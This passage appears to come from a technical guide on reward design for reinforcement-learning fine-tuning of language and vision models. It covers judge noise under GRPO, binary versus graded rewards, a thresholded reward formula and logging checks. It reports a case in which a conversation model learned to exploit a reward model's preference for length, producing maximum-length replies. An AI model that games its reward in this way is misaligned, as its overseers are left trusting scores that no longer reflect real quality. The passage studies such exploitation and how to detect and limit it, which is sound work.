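Shu and colleagues explain that judges can't reliably tell a quality of 0.7 from 0.8. Suppose four equally good rollouts get scores of 0.70, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.80 only because the judge is inconsistent. GRPO gives them advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, so the model trains on noise. If the judge instead gives yes-or-no verdicts and answers "yes" for all four, there is no update. But yes-or-no verdicts don't always reduce noise, because a small inconsistency can change a borderline rollout's reward from 0 to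 1.

IoU and F1 don't have this problem, because the same answer and reference always produce the same score. A reference box may be a few pixels off, but every rollout is scored against the same box, and the model can't learn to predict the errors if they are random. A judge can have a consistent bias across all questions, which the model can learn and exploit.

This happened when Zhang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model for empathetic conversation. They first used a 72-billion-parameter reward model that gives each reply a single score. It had picked the preferred reply in 98.0% of held-out pairs. In training, however, it gave long replies higher scores whatever their content, and the conversation model's replies quickly grew to the maximum length. The preferred replies in the reward model's own training data had usually been longer.

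When the reward was the estimated probability that a new reply was better than a good reference reply, the exploitation began at about 4,000 training samples instead of about 3,000. Rounding this probability to 0 or 1 delayed it further, but the paper shows this only in training curves from a single comparison.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a binary reward is clearer and harder to exploit. A simpler explanation is that it stops rising once the score passes the threshold. If greater length raises the probability from 0.6 to 0.95, the graded reward rises by 0.35, but the rounded one is 1 in both cases. Similarly, once a box passes an IoU threshold of 0.5, tightening it earns no further reward. This is a drawback when the score measures what the designer wants, but it limits exploitation when the score is only a rough substitute.

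#### Keeping the grades above a reference

Muhtar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Driven Curation of Remote Sensing Vision-Language Data via Learned Scoring Models*, use a compromise for open-ended questions about satellite images. If a learned model gives the new answer a score of f and the reference answer a score of f₀, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - e^{-\beta(f - f_0)} & \text{if } f > f_0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

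With β = 1, an answer that scores 0.1 above the reference gets a reward of 0.10, one that scores 1 above gets 0.63, and one that scores 3 above gets 0.95. An answer worse than the reference gets no partial credit, and the reward levels off as the score rises. This limits the incentive to exploit the scoring model but doesn't remove it.

They used this reward for open-ended questions and a 0-or-1 reward for questions with definite answers. With both rewards, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 64.5% on locating objects and 69.1% on a test of general knowledge about such images. With only the 0-or-1 reward, it scored 62.5% and 65.7%. That run had no reward for the open-ended questions, so its lower scores may reflect less varied training rather than a worse reward formula.

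### Checks that reveal a bad mixture

A combined reward can rise when only one of its parts does, so a higher total is weak evidence that the model is improving. The most important check is exact match, or accuracy at a fixed IoU threshold, on questions outside the training set. Only this kind of test revealed the decline of Verma's agent. The test needs enough questions to detect such a change. With 500 questions and an exact-match rate near 25%, the margin of error is about 4 points either way.

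It helps to log the spread of each reward component within each group, as well as the spread of the total. If a group's correctness scores are all equal but its totals differ, the update depends only on a secondary term, which probably happened often in Kansal and Jha's experiments. If the share of groups with identical totals rises, a gate may be too strict or a threshold may have risen too soon.

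A change in answer length can reveal a problem before accuracy falls. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, length and reward rose together as the model learned to exploit the scoring model. If short factual answers slowly get longer, the model may be adding second candidates. If they get shorter, it may be dropping doubtful details. Reading a few dozen answers is usually enough to find out why the length changed.

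The share of questions that an agent answers should be plotted separately. Otherwise, an agent that stops answering looks the same as one that answers badly, although the two problems need different fixes. For search agents, the average number of searches should be plotted too, because a penalty can suppress necessary searches as well as wasteful ones.

For boxes, a useful measure to log is the predicted area divided by the reference area. IoU alone can't show whether a box is too large or too small, because a box with half the object's area and one with twice the area can both have an IoU of 0.5. If the ratio keeps rising while the pass rate stays flat, the boxes are getting looser but still meeting the threshold. If it falls well below 1 while clicks remain accurate, the hit term is probably outweighing the overlap term. When the model must find several objects, the log should also include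 the number of boxes per image, because duplicate boxes can each have a normal area.
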